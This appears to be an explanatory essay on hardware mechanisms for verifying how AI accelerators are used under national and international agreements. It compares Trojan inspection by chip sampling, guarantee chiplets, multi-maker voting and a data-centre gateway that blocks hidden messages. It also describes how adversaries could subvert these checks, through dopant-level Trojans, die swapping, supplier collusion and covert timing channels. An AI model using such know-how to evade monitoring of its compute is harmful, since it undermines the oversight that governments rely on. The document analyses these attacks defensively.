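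### Scanning randomly chosen chips

Inspectors can check that the factory followed the published design by comparing finished chips with it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that international inspectors evaluate the designs and then examine a small number of randomly selected chips. They also propose monitoring the factories with human inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits, which they think could begin in less than a year. This monitoring would help detect secret production, but factory cameras can't reveal a changed transistor.

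Inspectors can image every chip without damaging it, or examine a small sample in much finer detail. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, the more realistic high-resolution methods destroy the chip, because they grind or etch it away to photograph it with an electron microscope.

As with the edge gateway's random checks, if 1% of the chips contain a Trojan, inspectors need a random sample of 299 to be 95% sure of including at least one of them. That is 0.3% of the accelerators at a site with 100,000. The Colossus 1 data centre cost about $46,500 per GPU, including the building, so destroying 299 accelerators should cost less than $14 million.

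This assumes that the microscope always reveals the Trojan. If inspectors recognise only one altered chip in ten, they need about 2,995 samples, and the cost rises tenfold. Some Trojans may be almost invisible, such as a dopant-level Trojan, which changes the tiny amounts of other elements that make parts of the silicon conduct but leaves the layout of the wires and transistors the same. If the method can't detect the change, inspecting more chips doesn't help.

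All About Circuits, a trade publication, describes researchers who compared electron-microscope images of chips with the original design files. The chips came from manufacturing processes labelled 28 to 90 nanometres, and the researchers acknowledged that the comparison needs qualified experts and advanced laboratory equipment. Leading accelerators use much finer processes. A guarantee block resists tampering best on the compute die, but it is also hardest to inspect there because it has to use the same process as the rest of the die. A separate chiplet could use an older process that is easier to image.

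Rival inspectors also have to agree about what they find. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a post on Flashbots' forum, sketches a procedure for this:

1. The parties register every chip in a batch.
2. They may add some chips with deliberate changes, and commit in advance to evidence of which ones they are.
3. A public source of random numbers determines which chips go to which laboratory.

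The planted chips would show whether a laboratory can find changes, but a false accusation is harder to deal with. The analysis may destroy the secret key that identifies the chip, so if a laboratory claimed to have found a Trojan, nobody might be able to prove which chip it had examined. Such a dispute between hostile states could do as much damage as a real Trojan.

### A chiplet from another supplier

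The verifier might trust a guarantee chiplet more if it came from a company independent of the accelerator maker. The verifier could inspect that company's design and factory, and destructively test a sample of chiplets before the rest go into packages. Destroying 299 small chiplets would cost far less than destroying 299 accelerators.

After the inspection, however, a company that probably works for the accelerator maker has to package the remaining chiplets. It could use a substitute that looks the same from outside. Inspectors would have to supervise the assembly or open a sample of finished packages, and opening packages again adds the cost of the destroyed accelerators.

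In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examine this problem from chip design through manufacture and conclude that no single technique provides sufficient protection. Cankaya and colleagues, summarising the paper, name three attacks that a highly capable adversary might use: malicious circuit designs bought from third parties, dopant-level Trojans, and swapping a die in the package. A software update cannot fix any of these once the chip is in use.

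Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm. They also propose neutral verification authorities and ways for companies to share data without exposing their secrets. They are optimistic that such shared methods could support cooperation even between geopolitical competitors.

Their conclusion implies that, for a package assembled from many suppliers' dies, the verifier has to check the assembly and every other die that the guarantee depends on, as well as the guarantee chiplet. This is an inference, but small doubts about each component add up. A Rubin GPU has 12 main components. If a verifier were 99% sure of each one, and the risks were independent, it would be only 89% sure of them all (0.99^12).

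An interlock leaves the verifier less to check, because the verifier can treat the compute die as a black box and focus on the guarantee chiplet, the wiring around it and any other path for data out of the package. Semiconductor Engineering reports the view that a package with chiplets from several vendors is largely as secure as its least secure chiplet. With an interlock, security depends heavily on whether that chiplet can send data around the interlock.

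The silicon interposer needs close attention because it determines which dies connect to each other. *InterPUF* (2026), which concerns interposers with reconfigurable connections, argues that the interposer has to be a verifiable root of trust because so much of the package's security depends on it. An ordinary interposer contains only wiring, which is much coarser than the circuits of a compute die, so inspectors could look for an extra wire more easily than for an altered transistor.

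### Several processors that have to agree

In Petrie and Aarne's three-maker scheme, the guarantee processors all run the same instructions and compare results, much as safety-critical electronics do to catch faults. A majority vote decides, though the makers could instead require all three to approve.

The table shows what each rule would achieve if every processor had a 10% chance of being under an adversary's control. The last column adds a 5% chance that one shared flaw gives the adversary control of all three. These figures are only illustrative.

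| Rule | Adversary can approve forbidden work | Adversary can block permitted work | Adversary can approve forbidden work, with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One processor decides | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Two of three decide | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| All three must approve | 0.1% | 27% | 5.1% |

Requiring all three to approve gives the best protection against cheating, but it lets any one of them stop the accelerator, a sabotage risk that Petrie and Aarne mention. The last column shows that a small chance of a shared flaw removes most of the benefit of having three makers. Such a flaw is plausible because the makers might use the same foundry, design software or licensed circuit block. Their suppliers might also collude. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, examines that danger and places the risk of hardware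 Trojans mainly in the early stages of design and manufacture. The circuit that counts the votes also needs checking, although it can be very small.

A majority vote between rival states also requires both to trust a third party. If one state controls the first processor, its rival controls the second, and a neutral country makes the third, then the third processor decides whenever the two states disagree. But Petrie and colleagues propose guarantee processors precisely because a third party that all major powers trust is so hard to find.

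### Doing without a processor that both sides trust

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the problem. In their gateway at the edge of the data centre, each side relies only on its own processors and watches what the other side's processors send out.

The gateway generates each random number from two inputs, one from a device the operator brings and one from a device the verifier brings. Each device picks a number and sends a commitment, which fixes the number without revealing it. Once both have committed, they disclose their numbers. The gateway combines the two bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits match and 1 where they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random as long as at least one device chose at random, so neither side can use it to hide a message.

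They treat the traffic fingerprints the same way. The operator checks the verifier's processor output through an optical splitter. The operator's own device then controls when the fingerprints go out, so their timing can't carry secrets. The verifier uses a second splitter to check that this device hasn't altered them. Both sides still have to trust the splitters, but these have no logic that could hide a Trojan.

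The gateway is a strong answer to Ilhan and colleagues' findings because it can contain a corrupted chip and still produce evidence both sides can check. It could also be ready much sooner than new accelerator hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. They accept that transparent supply chains could add more protection, but their design doesn't rely on them.

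The approach still requires both sides to trust the physical monitoring of the building and the separate facility that reruns the calculations. The verifier must be able to trust the facility's results, and the operator must be sure that it won't leak the data. Cankaya and colleagues leave the facility's design to other work, but suggest it could use hardware nobody trusts if similar network taps control what goes in and out.

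The gateway only records evidence, but the same principle could be used to block traffic if each side placed its own gate on the link, one after the other. Forbidden traffic would pass only if both gates let it through. But each state could then halt the other's data centre, and a government that depends on AI for its economy or defence is unlikely to accept that.

### A regulator at home and a rival abroad

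A domestic regulator with legal power over the chip maker has other ways to build trust, such as demanding design files, questioning engineers, inspecting factories and punishing false statements. It needs to satisfy only itself and its courts, so the maker can show its secrets to a few inspectors without publishing them. The main adversary is then the accelerator's owner, and a mechanism in the package or on the die works best against the owner.

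Such a mechanism also moves with the accelerator when someone resells or smuggles it, whereas a gateway stays in the building. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, reported that people were already smuggling AI chips and argued that export controls alone were inadequate. A regulator worried about smuggling therefore has good reason to want the mechanism on the chip.

The regulator may not need the strongest hardware, though. Petrie and Aarne suggest that, within one country, cloud providers could check how customers use accelerators. They also think verification software backed by confidential computing may be enough there, since an owner would struggle to hide a major effort to break it.

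The Chip Security Act, the best-known US bill on the subject, would require less than a guarantee processor. As introduced in Congress in May 2025, it would require advanced AI chips to have, before export, a way of verifying their location. A location check doesn't need an interlock or access to the accelerator's data. The US government's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 placed duties on data centres instead. Petrie and colleagues say it required extensive security measures, from 2026, at some foreign sites that run export-controlled models. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

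Between rival states, one government's legal power over the chip maker gives the other less reason to trust the mechanism. If Washington can order NVIDIA to add a guarantee processor, Beijing has to consider that Washington could also order a hidden backdoor. Washington would have the same worry about a processor in a Chinese accelerator, and an inspection that satisfies one government may do little to convince the other.

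Remote control would make these parties more suspicious. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might block an accelerator unless it installs a firmware update every three months or so, and that a group of states could control the rules. Petrie and colleagues would keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. But whoever can withhold the updates can still stop the accelerators, so a state would want firm assurance that it would keep receiving them before it agreed.

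Aarne and Petrie (2025) write in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that guarantee processors have their most distinctive advantages in international governance. That is plausible, since rival states have few other ways to make binding promises about future computing. But the hardware is also hardest to trust in that setting. Petrie and colleagues propose that all the relevant parties monitor the supply chain until they are satisfied, which would mean admitting a rival's inspectors to some of the world's most secretive factories.

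Rival states would therefore probably prefer to start with external devices, which they can build separately, inspect and replace. These devices would give them evidence about past use, and they would have to rely on the threat of a political response to deter violations. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification between states, so a mechanism inside the package could contribute evidence without the whole agreement depending on it. A state that still suspected a backdoor could accept the mechanism in that role, provided that it could not stop the accelerator or send data past the external devices.
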